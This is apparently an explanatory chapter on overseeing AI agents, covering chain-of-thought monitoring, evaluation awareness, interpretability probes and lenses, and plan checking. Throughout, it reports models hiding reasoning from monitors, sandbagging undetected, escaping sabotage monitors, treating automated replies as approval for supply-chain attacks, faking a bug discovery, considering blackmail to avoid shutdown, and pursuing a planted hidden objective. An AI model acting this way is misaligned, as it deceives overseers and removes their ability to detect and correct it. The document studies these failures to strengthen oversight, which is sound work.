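How hard a task has to be before a model needs to write out its reasoning depends on the model. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra could solve about half of a set of maths problems that take people around 30 minutes, without writing any reasoning. The next best model managed only problems that take people about an eighth as long. An overseer who relies on an agent's need to write out its reasoning therefore has to check that the need still exists whenever the developer releases a new model.

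A model that has to write out its working may still be able to leave out its motive. For example, an agent that collects strangers' records may need to note which ones it has opened and which remain, but can do so without mentioning why it wants them. The monitor then has to recognise the problem from the working alone.

Emmons and colleagues warn that monitorability could disappear if developers adopt latent reasoning, in which a model carries intermediate results forward as numbers instead of text. The news outlet The Information reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had developed Astra partly with a technique that makes the model more capable but hides some of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report confused but gave no details, according to Infobae.

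### Faithful reasoning and useful reasoning

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the model's behaviour. Researchers can't measure this directly, because they can't yet read a model's internal computation as a line of reasoning. Monitorability is easier to test, since it concerns only how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the evidence it has. In an example from OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves that intention out.

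A monitor can learn something from unfaithful reasoning. Suppose the airline's agent writes that it will skip the check for flown legs because the customer is in a hurry, when the real reason is that its training rewarded short conversations. The explanation is wrong, but the monitor still learns, before the cancellation, that the agent is about to skip a required step. Faithful reasoning can also mislead a monitor. If the agent has misread the policy and sincerely writes that the policy allows the refund, a monitor that accepts this claim will miss the violation.

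Emmons and colleagues measured two properties that make reasoning easier to monitor. *Legibility* is whether a reader can follow the text. *Coverage* is whether the text contains all the reasoning the reader would need to reach the same answer. Reasoning in a language the reader doesn't know could have full coverage but poor legibility. A clearly written argument with its middle steps missing would be legible but have poor coverage.

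They had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, score legibility and coverage from 0 to 4. To test the scorer, they damaged some good reasoning in known ways. Rewriting it in an invented language or a simple code cut the legibility score to 2 or less. Removing steps lowered the coverage score, though the remaining text often stayed legible.

They then applied the scorer to five models on difficult benchmarks, including graduate-level science and competition maths. They used only correct answers, because muddled reasoning behind a wrong answer might just mean that the question was too hard. The average scores, as percentages of the maximum, were:

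| | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

A few answers fell short because DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese and GPT-OSS 120B sometimes gave a final solution that its reasoning never mentioned. Researchers have seen less readable text elsewhere. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found models using ordinary words such as "illusions" in consistent but opaque ways, according to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*.

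A model that explains a maths problem clearly won't necessarily write down an intention to break a rule. The benchmarks gave the models no occasion to misbehave. Emmons and colleagues recommend their measure as an early warning for developers, alongside tests on models that try to evade monitoring. The scores also don't reflect whether a model acts on its reasoning. An agent could conclude that it should refuse a refund, pay it anyway, and still score well on legibility.

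### Influences that models leave out

In April 2025, Anthropic researchers tested whether models mention in their reasoning what changed their answers. They added hints to test questions, such as a remark that an expert favours answer C. When a model switched to the hinted answer, probably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints favoured. The models often invented justifications for these answers without mentioning the hints.

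The airline could have the same problem if a customer's file says that she is a friend of the manager. If this note changed the agent's decision, and the agent mentioned such influences as rarely as Claude 3.7 Sonnet does, it would leave the note out of its reasoning about three times in four. The supervisor could learn more by running the same request with and without the note and comparing the decisions.

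These results are consistent with the argument about hard tasks, because a model can use a hint to choose C without working anything out. The hint experiments therefore raise the most concern about influences that take effect in a single step, such as a bias towards some customers.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava replied in July 2026 that failing to mention a hint doesn't make reasoning unfaithful, since the hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. Exame reports that, for some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. For example, if a model mentions the hint in 25% of cases, and half of the rest are faithful by another measure, the share of explanations counted as faithful rises to about 62%.

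A developer who wants to know whether the written steps contributed to the answer could reasonably accept reasoning that never mentions the hint. But a supervisor investigating whether the note about the manager swayed the agent needs the reasoning to mention the note if it had an influence.

### Training that teaches a model to keep quiet

Baker and colleagues penalised a model in training when a monitor found an intention to cheat in its reasoning. With enough of this training, the model stopped writing about its intention to cheat but often continued to cheat. The monitor raised fewer alerts, so a developer would have had less evidence of the cheating.

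OpenAI avoided a similar problem in its confession experiment by never letting an admission reduce the reward for the main answer. For the same reason, Baker and colleagues recommended against putting strong training pressure directly on the chain of thought, even though developers then have to tolerate some reasoning they dislike.

Researchers also measure controllability, which is a model's ability to change its reasoning on request. In one task, a model has to answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome" in its reasoning. A low score is reassuring, because a model that can't control its reasoning probably can't disguise it. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded only 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes an older model, GPT-5.2, that had to avoid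 the word "XOR". The model used the word, noted the mistake in its reasoning, and then used the word four more times.

GPT-6 Astra does much better. Financial Express reports that it followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases when its reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. The three models in this later test had reasoning of similar length, so their figures can be compared with each other. The figure for GPT-5.4 isn't directly comparable, because it comes from longer reasoning, which is harder for models to control.

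### Why GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, acknowledged that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI's testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes escaped OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

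In one evaluation, Astra wrote less reasoning when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading, even without an instruction to evade monitoring. However, shorter reasoning doesn't seem to explain the whole decline in monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, the safety report that OpenAI published with the model, as finding lower monitorability than Sol's "across most output token lengths".

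OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking text, and inferred that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the argument that models have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks. In *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, Bensinger (2026) likewise reports that the model can't yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems.

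But a task that Astra can do with little written reasoning may still be dangerous. Financial Express reports that some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained no chain of thought, only tool calls. Those settings allow a model to reason at length but don't force it to. A chain-of-thought monitor would have had nothing to read in these attacks, but an action-only monitor could have examined the calls.

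OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI has other evidence too, including tests of whether models respect security boundaries. The simulation result is encouraging, but flags are harder to interpret when the two models differ in monitorability. If a monitor caught, hypothetically, 80% of Sol's violations and only 40% of Astra's, Astra would receive half as many flags even if both models misbehaved equally often. The overseer therefore needs to estimate how many violations the monitor misses for each model before she treats fewer flags as evidence of better behaviour.

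The decline seems to have continued with GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He doubts that OpenAI has a plan to reverse this and expects that such monitoring will soon have little value where it matters most. He accepts, however, that monitors can still catch some sabotage and escape attempts when they see both reasoning and actions.

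### When more reasoning made a monitor worse

One comparison in the GPT-6.2 system card suggests that giving a monitor more evidence can make it worse at finding violations. In a simulated security exercise, AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it was given the log of actions, and 51% when AISI added the full reasoning, as Exame reports.

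The card doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse. If both percentages are rounded shares of the same set of records, the smallest set that could produce them has 37. With at least that many records, a 32-point difference would be unlikely to result from chance alone. But if many of the records came from the same few scenarios, the result might not hold for others.

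The two percentages also leave out false alarms. When given the reasoning, the monitor may have become worse at distinguishing violations from harmless behaviour, or it may have raised fewer alerts of every kind. Lowering the alert threshold would fix only the second problem.

One plausible explanation is that the agent's reasoning persuaded the monitor. In AISI's earlier simulations, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before an attack and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning described the reply as probably automated. A monitor may accept a confident statement in the reasoning that the attack has approval, whereas without the reasoning it would have to judge that from the request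 and the reply.

AISI also said that models from the same family may have similar blind spots, which could lead to correlated failures. Giving the same records to another company's model would help check for this, but OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models. AISI says this restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

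Other studies, including the OpenAI work from 2025, have found the opposite effect. Exame also cites research presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in which the reasoning helped monitors find problems that they missed when they saw only the actions. These studies used different agents, monitors and tasks, so the AISI result doesn't overturn them. But given that result, an overseer should test both kinds of monitor on her own agent before assuming that the one that reads more text is better.

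She can also run both and investigate when either raises an alert. This combination can't miss more violations than the better monitor does alone, so on AISI's records it would have missed at most 19%. It would miss fewer if the reasoning exposed some violations that the actions didn't. But it would also raise more false alarms, because each monitor adds its own.

### When a model recognises a test

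Overseers usually rely on tests to choose a threshold or predict how often an agent will break a rule. These tests are informative only if the agent behaves in them roughly as it will in real use. That is less likely if the model recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra completed simulated attacks on the software supply chain (code that other people's programs depend on) in 29.2% of runs. AISI named the model's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of this result, because the model might have behaved differently if it had thought the targets were real.

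The usual worry is that a model will behave better when it suspects a test, and some evidence supports this. In the 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, training reduced covert rule-breaking by the model o3 from 13.0% to 0.4% of cases. But models often wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. The Decoder reports that covert actions became more common when the researchers removed such statements and rarer when they added them. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models getting better at recognising tests.

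Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction. They compared six models' behaviour in an OpenAI safety test with their behaviour in similar situations in records from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, after removing details that could identify users. The test measured whether an agent respected a warning it came across during a long task. All six models did so less often in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

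Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that, depending on the model, the reasoning mentioned a possible evaluation in 57.0–83.7% of test attempts but only 4.6–23.5% of the real cases. Overall, the models respected the warning in 46.1% of test attempts. The rate was 61.3% when they guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, but 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in material that the agent reads. A model that expects planted instructions may well decide it should ignore a warning.

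Those figures show an association, and models that guess correctly might also be better at the task for other reasons. Hsu and Arnesen therefore changed what they told the models. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference to the results. Telling them the correct objective or an incorrect one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions. This is good evidence that a model's beliefs about the objective affect its behaviour. It may also help explain why the earlier study found that test awareness improved behaviour, if its models could easily guess that the researchers wanted honesty.

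An overseer can't simply correct for the gap, because its size varies widely between models. If a new model respected warnings in 46% of test cases, and its gap fell within the range seen in the six models tested, it might respect them in 56% to 83% of real cases. But its gap may fall outside that range, or even go in the opposite direction. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test and real cases only approximately and that six models are a small sample.

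The test was still useful for comparing models. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, models that scored better also tended to do better in real use. An airline could therefore use test scores to help it choose between two agents, even if it couldn't use them to forecast how many improper refunds it would pay.

Measures of evaluation awareness count only the suspicions that a model writes down. A model could recognise a test without mentioning it, especially if it has become less likely to write down incriminating information in general. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of awareness than GPT-6 Astra. thezvi suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra underperformed in some biological tests because it sensed that they were tests, whether or not it consciously chose to. That would explain why some scores fell slightly, but he offers it only as his best reading of the results.

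Training may encourage this kind of reasoning. OpenAI uses the term "metagaming" for reasoning about how somebody will grade, reward or oversee the model, and found that it became more common during training meant to improve capabilities. This makes sense because training rewards high scores, and guessing what a grader wants can help a model get them. In a later note to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warned that readers should consider evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring when interpreting the absence of observed failures.

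The problem also affects the monitor's threshold. If the airline's agent writes longer or more candid reasoning in tests than with real customers, the monitor will miss more violations in real use than the tests suggested. Planted violations may also contain clues that make them easier to spot, such as a customer whose story doesn't match her booking history.

More realistic tests should help. OpenAI sometimes takes real conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model continue from the same point. For tasks with tools, another language model simulates the tool results, and inconsistencies in those results can reveal the simulation. OpenAI has found that stronger models are better at noticing these inconsistencies, so newer models may recognise that an environment is simulated even if earlier ones did not.

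For some rules, the airline could also directly measure the gap between tests and real use. Its booking records show whether the agent checked for flown legs before each cancellation, so the airline can compare the rates in tests and with real customers without relying on anything the agent wrote. If the agent checked in 99% of tests but only 90% of real cancellations, the supervisor would know that the tests overstated how often it checks. But measuring the gap for rare behaviour would take a great many conversations. If the agent opened strangers' records in one real conversation in 50,000, the airline would see this about once every five days.

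## Reading goals and plans from a model's internal activity

When GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated attacks without writing any reasoning, a monitor could read only its tool calls. But the network still had to compute those calls, and researchers with access to a model's internals can record that computation. An overseer who could find the agent's goal or next steps in that record wouldn't have to rely on what the agent wrote.

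A language model converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector, partly by copying information from earlier tokens. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into a probability for every possible next token. The intermediate vectors are called activations. People can't read them directly, but the model's decisions have to pass through them, as *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations* (2026) points out. In a model with 40 layers and 2,048 numbers per token at each layer, a conversation of 5,000 tokens produces about 410 million unlabelled numbers.

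### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that looks for one property in the activations. Suppose the airline wants to know whether its agent has registered that a customer has already flown. Staff label several thousand conversations as "flown" or "not flown" and record the activation just before the agent's first action in each. An algorithm then gives every number in the activation a weight, so that the weighted sum is high for the first group and low for the second. For a new activation h, the probe computes

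p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)),

where w is the list of weights and b is a constant. If an activation had only two numbers, 1.5 and 0.5, with weights of 2 and −1 and b = 0, the sum would be 2.5 and p about 0.92. The calculation is cheap enough that OpenAI uses probes as a first screen.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that Bürger and colleagues trained in 2024 on true and false statements. In small models such as Llama-3-8B, the middle layers best predicted whether a statement was true. A model that gives a wrong answer may therefore have contained the information it needed. If the airline's agent refunded a customer who had flown, a probe could help the supervisor tell whether the agent had missed that fact or had represented it internally and paid anyway.

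The probe learns whatever separates the labelled examples, which may not be the property its makers intended. If most of the "flown" customers complained about their flights, the probe may detect complaints and miss a customer who flew but doesn't mention it. It also covers only the property the staff chose to look for, so a probe for flown legs won't reveal that the agent is about to open strangers' records.

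### Feature and circuit analysis

Researchers can also break activations into parts without choosing a property beforehand. Individual neurons usually respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few components from a very large set:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a fixed direction and almost every a is zero. The components are called features. To label one, researchers read the passages in which it is most active and judge what they have in common.

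*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using 30 million features. For a given prompt, the researchers graphed which features increased or reduced others on the way to the output. When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

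The same method showed that the model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong. The model added 36 and 59 by estimating the total along one path and working out the last digit along another. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the 1, the standard method taught in school.

The graph describes a substitute network that only approximates the original, and it doesn't show what determines which earlier tokens the model copies information from. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. An airline couldn't yet rely on this method to explain every refund.

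### Turning activations into text

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words. It estimates which words would become more likely, now or later, if the activation changed slightly. The researchers measured this effect across a thousand texts and averaged it, which gave one matrix for each layer ℓ:

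J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation at layer ℓ and token t, and t′ is the same token or a later one. Multiplying a new activation by this matrix and applying the model's usual last step gives a score for every word. Averaging picks out what an activation generally makes the model more likely to say, even if the model doesn't say it in this text. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to give the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer.

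The lens can show only concepts that fit in a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Some of its word lists made no sense to the researchers. A list also doesn't show how its words relate to each other. If "refund", "flown" and "forbidden" all appear before the airline agent's next call, the agent may be about to refuse the refund or to pay it.

Other methods produce whole sentences. Researchers can insert an activation into a prompt and have the model describe it, or train another model to answer questions about activations. A natural-language autoencoder turns an activation into a description, then tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Sentences can express relationships that a list of words can't, but Gurnee and colleagues warn that these methods take more compute and may confabulate details that have no basis in the activation. An overseer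 who reads "the agent intends to deceive the customer" therefore needs a way to check it.

### Showing that a representation causes behaviour

A model can represent something without using it. Gurnee and colleagues demonstrated this with eight short passages, one of them in Spanish. The word "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whether the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or spot a switch to another language. When the researchers replaced the "Spanish" component of the activations with the "French" one, the model named the language as French and the author as Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed an inserted French sentence. Someone who read only the lens might have assumed that the word mattered equally in all four tasks.

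To find out whether a representation causes behaviour, researchers have to change it and see whether the behaviour changes. If removing it changes the output, the model was probably relying on it. A change in output after adding it shows that the model can respond to it, but not that it normally does. Researchers also need to compare these effects with those of random changes of similar size, because any large enough disturbance can alter what a network does.

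### Rhymes planned a line ahead

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans how a line of verse will end before writing it, even though the model writes one token at a time. They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyme. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The second line ended with "rabbit", its seventh word.

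Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model end the line with "habit" instead and change the words leading up to it. The researchers then inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70% of cases. In the "rabbit" example, such changes worked only when made at the line break. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they studied. In the rest, the model may not have planned, or the researchers' features may not have captured the plan.

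Other models often represent the coming rhyme without relying on it. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui) tested the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. Probes could read the rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more easily in larger models. But when Ma and Rui swapped activations between runs, they found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information. Probes alone would have suggested that many more of these models plan this way.

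*What's the plan?* seems to conflict with this, because it changed the rhyme in many models by adding a vector to their activations. Both results could hold if models can follow an inserted plan for a word but rarely form such a plan themselves. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* supports this explanation. It counts a representation as a plan only if it causes both a later word and the earlier words that prepare for it, as when a feature for "accountant" makes a model write "an" instead of "a" and then "accountant". By this standard, even large models seldom planned far ahead in couplets, although steering them towards a planned word could elicit some planning.

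An overseer would want warning of an improper refund several tool calls ahead, and a rhyme gives her at most a line of text.

### Routes through a puzzle

Researchers have read much longer plans from a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in simulator. The network played on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. Some pushes can't be undone and make the puzzle unsolvable, so planning ahead helps.

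For every square, the researchers trained one probe to predict the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another to predict the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either prediction could be "never", meaning not for the rest of the game. Together, the predictions map the player's remaining route. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others.

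Each probe used the 32 numbers that one layer held for a square to choose among five answers, so it had only 160 weights. It was probably too simple to solve the puzzle itself, and probes given only the board did far worse. When the researchers made the player stand still for the first five steps, the decoded routes became more accurate, which suggests that the network was still improving its plan.

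They then tested whether the network followed these plans. They built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a longer one. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route, and a direction vector pointing towards the longer one. The change counted as a success only if the player solved the level by the longer route. The table compares these vectors with random vectors of similar size, over 200 levels of each type.

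| Layer changed | Player's route: probe vectors | Player's route: random vectors | Box's route: probe vectors | Box's route: random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, perhaps because almost any disturbance can divert the network from the short route. The probe vectors still did much better, which is good evidence that the network acts on the plans the probes decode.

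This is closer than the rhyme experiments to what the airline's supervisor wants, because she could compare such a map with the agent's declared plan. But the plan is unusually easy to find in this puzzle, because the network keeps separate numbers for each square and the researchers could list every kind of move in advance. A language model has no set place in its activations for "the reservation I will open next".

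### Look-ahead in chess

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) looked for planning in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine. Leela normally searches through possible moves, but the researchers switched this search off and studied only the network that suggests a move from the current position.

"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" started with 900,000 chess puzzles and kept the 22,500 that the Leela network solved and a weaker version didn't. In these positions, a probe of Leela's internal activity could predict, with 92% accuracy, the player's best next move after the opponent replies.

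To test whether Leela used this information, they changed each position slightly so that the best move was different. They then copied activations from the changed position into Leela's processing of the original, one square at a time. Copying the activations for the square where the piece would land two turns later had a large effect, enough in one layer to lower the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square, excluding the changed square and the landing square of the immediate move, would on average have lowered it only to about 37%.

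*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) later found that Leela could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considered several lines of play. The way it did this varied a lot between positions.

Jenner and colleagues measured the 92% on difficult puzzles that Leela got right, so they already knew which line to look for. The figure therefore doesn't estimate how well an overseer could forecast Leela's play in general. A network can also represent a good line and then play something else. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles whose correct solutions the network "forgets", and attributes such failures to learned preferences that override its look-ahead. In those positions, a monitor that read the winning line from the activations would have predicted the wrong move.

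### Forecasting what an agent will do next

Researchers have recently begun applying probes to language-model agents. *Context–Answer Metamodels* (2026) lists earlier probes that predict, before a model begins its answer, how the answer will be structured, whether it will be correct and how likely the model is to invent something. It also cites a 2026 probe by Kortukov and colleagues that predicts a model's later behaviour from its activations while it reasons.

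All of these methods need someone to choose what to predict. *Context–Answer Metamodels* instead forecasts the average activation over the whole answer. Since the same prompt can produce different answers, the method also forecasts how they will vary. An overseer would still have to interpret the forecast activation, and the variation limits how precisely she could predict any one answer.

A forecast for an agent can look better than it is if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose the airline's agent fails with most group bookings and succeeds with most single ones. A probe that only detects group bookings will predict failure fairly well, but it won't help the supervisor tell which group booking is going wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) separates the difficulty of a task from the failure of a particular run by comparing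 successful and failed runs of the same task. Its probes read the activations after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns, and the researchers test them on tasks outside the training data. They also compare the probes with a simple forecast based on run length, since a long run may be a sign of trouble.

A probe can also detect what might cause an agent to depart from its declared plan. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses one to detect when an agent has come across planted instructions. The system then inserts a short text at the start of the agent's reasoning. The supervisor learns that someone may be trying to redirect the agent, but not how the agent will respond.

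An agent's declared plan leaves a trace in its activations, but the trace weakens quickly. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) measured this trace on 80 tasks in the household simulation ALFWorld. At the agent's second action, the trace was about a quarter as strong as at the first. The drop was similar for all six types of task and for plans of different lengths. On unfamiliar tasks, a probe predicted the trace's remaining strength more accurately than a forecast based only on the number of actions taken.

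An agent can usually reread its written plan, so a weaker trace of the plan in its activations doesn't mean that it has abandoned the plan. The text may be a better guide than the activations to what the agent declared, and an overseer can check the agent's actions against it directly.

### Searching for a planted objective

Reading a goal is harder than reading a next move, because the same goal can lead to very different actions. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether auditors could identify a model's goal. They trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it.

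The objective involved reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a supposed study of reward models' biases, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to satisfy some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to satisfy biases that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim to please reward models.

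The three teams that found the objective had access to the model's internals and its training data, while the fourth team could only converse with it. Since the training data included documents that described the biases, the result is better evidence for giving auditors broad access than for reading activations alone. An overseer looking for a goal that arose by accident may have no such documents.

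Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model's features. In training documents, one feature was active almost only where the text mentioned the invented study or its biases. The feature was also active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of the same 100 messages without the conversation format. The objective had apparently become part of how the model represented its role as an assistant.

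Suppressing this feature and several related ones changed the model's behaviour. The model often followed a requested poem with a second poem about the task, a bias it had never practised. Suppression reduced the probability of this from about 48% to 12%. When answering a question about law schools, the model had recommended calling the emergency services in 42% of samples and voting in 56%. Suppression reduced these rates to 6% and 0%. A single representation therefore contributed to several behaviours that an observer might never have connected.

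By contrast, the model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient mainly because it directly associated chocolate with recipes, and the features for the biases played only a small part. Repeated training seems to have turned this bias into a habit, which an overseer could miss if she looked only for the objective behind it.

Gurnee and colleagues applied the Jacobian lens to a version of the same model. The lens consistently showed "reward" or "bias" at the start of the model's answers, even for questions such as 17 times 23, and never showed either word in a comparison model without the objective. This required no specially trained probe. But the researchers already knew the objective and counted those two words. An auditor who didn't know it would also have seen "assistant", "chat" and "prompt" in the lens's list of words, and would have had to work out which ones mattered.

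### Recognising a possibility and intending to act on it

Anthropic has also used the lens on models without a planted objective. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "blackmail", "survival" and "threatening". Gurnee and colleagues interpret these as signs that the model was considering coercion. The model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, so a monitoring system that treated such words as evidence of intent could have raised a false alarm.

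The words could mean that the model was considering blackmail, or that it recognised that the emails made blackmail possible. A careful human assistant would notice that too. A list of concepts often doesn't show the supervisor which option the model will choose.

The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional", so the researchers removed the components for these and related words. The model then wrote that it was in a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs (about 7%). Recognising the test had therefore been one reason for its good behaviour, although it still refused in most runs, often on ethical grounds. When models behave differently in tests, this intervention could give an overseer some evidence of what an agent might do if it thought the situation was real.

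The lens showed clearer evidence of an intention in another model, Claude Opus 4.6, which failed to find a bug in some software and decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The word "fake" appeared in the lens as the model wrote that it would "add" something, before it had written anything about deception. The lens would have given a monitor a short warning of the deception the model went on to describe.

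A third experiment is harder to interpret. Gurnee and colleagues studied a model that had read invented documents about cheating on coding tasks and then learned to cheat in training. On ordinary coding requests, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" as the model began its answers. But the lens had already shown many of these words after the model read the documents, before it had practised any cheating. They may partly reflect what the documents taught it to associate with code, so they don't show that it intended to cheat on a particular request.

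### Goals that nobody planted

Some behaviour may leave no sign in the lens. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model could break lines of text at the right width without its character count appearing in the lens. The count appeared only when the model had to report it or use it in a further calculation. They warn that a well-practised harmful behaviour could also bypass the representations they can read. The chocolate recommendations suggest that this worry is realistic, since a habit had largely replaced the goal as their cause.

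Probes have a related weakness because they need labelled examples, and nobody can label examples of a goal that nobody has thought of. An overseer might train a probe on models that researchers have given hidden objectives, but a goal that arose by accident could look different inside the network. Even a probe that performed well on the original test data could become less accurate when the developer updates the model or the airline uses the model for a new kind of work.

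Goals that last for days present another difficulty. A language model computes its activations from its weights and the text in its context, so a goal can persist from one conversation to the next only if it is in the weights or in text the agent will read again, such as a file of notes. An overseer can read the notes. A goal in the weights might be active in every conversation, like the feature for reward-model biases, but it needn't appear as a plan, and on most days the agent might only do its assigned work.

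None of these methods has yet found a long-term goal that nobody had planted. The invented software bug was a real, unplanted case of deception, but the intention concerned only the current task. The planted objective persisted across conversations, and researchers could check their findings against a known answer. They have no such answer when they search for an unplanted goal, so finding nothing could mean either that the model has no such goal or that the method missed it.

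If a search suggested that a representation encoded a long-term goal, the overseer could suppress it and see whether several apparently unrelated behaviours changed together, as the poems and the emergency calls did. Such a joint change would be good evidence of a common cause. To call that cause a long-term goal, she would also need to show that the agent gives up something now for a later result, which would probably mean watching its behaviour over many days.

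## Checking a plan before it is carried out

An overseer who can't read an agent's long-term goals from its activations can still check the steps the agent proposes. But a plan in English is hard for a program to check. For example, "Confirm eligibility, then cancel" doesn't specify which tool call counts as confirmation, or what the agent will do if the customer is ineligible.

### Plans as states and transitions

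In Soteria, He and colleagues have the agent write its plan in a small programming language. The result is a *guarded transition system*, a flowchart with exact rules. Each *state* is a stage of the procedure, and each *transition* leads from one state to another, with at most one action, such as a tool call, on the way. A *guard* is a condition that must be true before the agent can take a transition. The faulty cancellation plan looks like this:

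| State | Tool call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Look up | Fetch the reservation | Check age |
| Check age | Calculate hours since booking | Check rules |
| Check rules | None | Cancel if hours ≤ 24, otherwise Not permitted |
| Cancel | Cancel the reservation | Done |

"Done" and "Not permitted" are end states. "Done" means that the agent has completed the request, and "Not permitted" means that it has stopped without changing anything.

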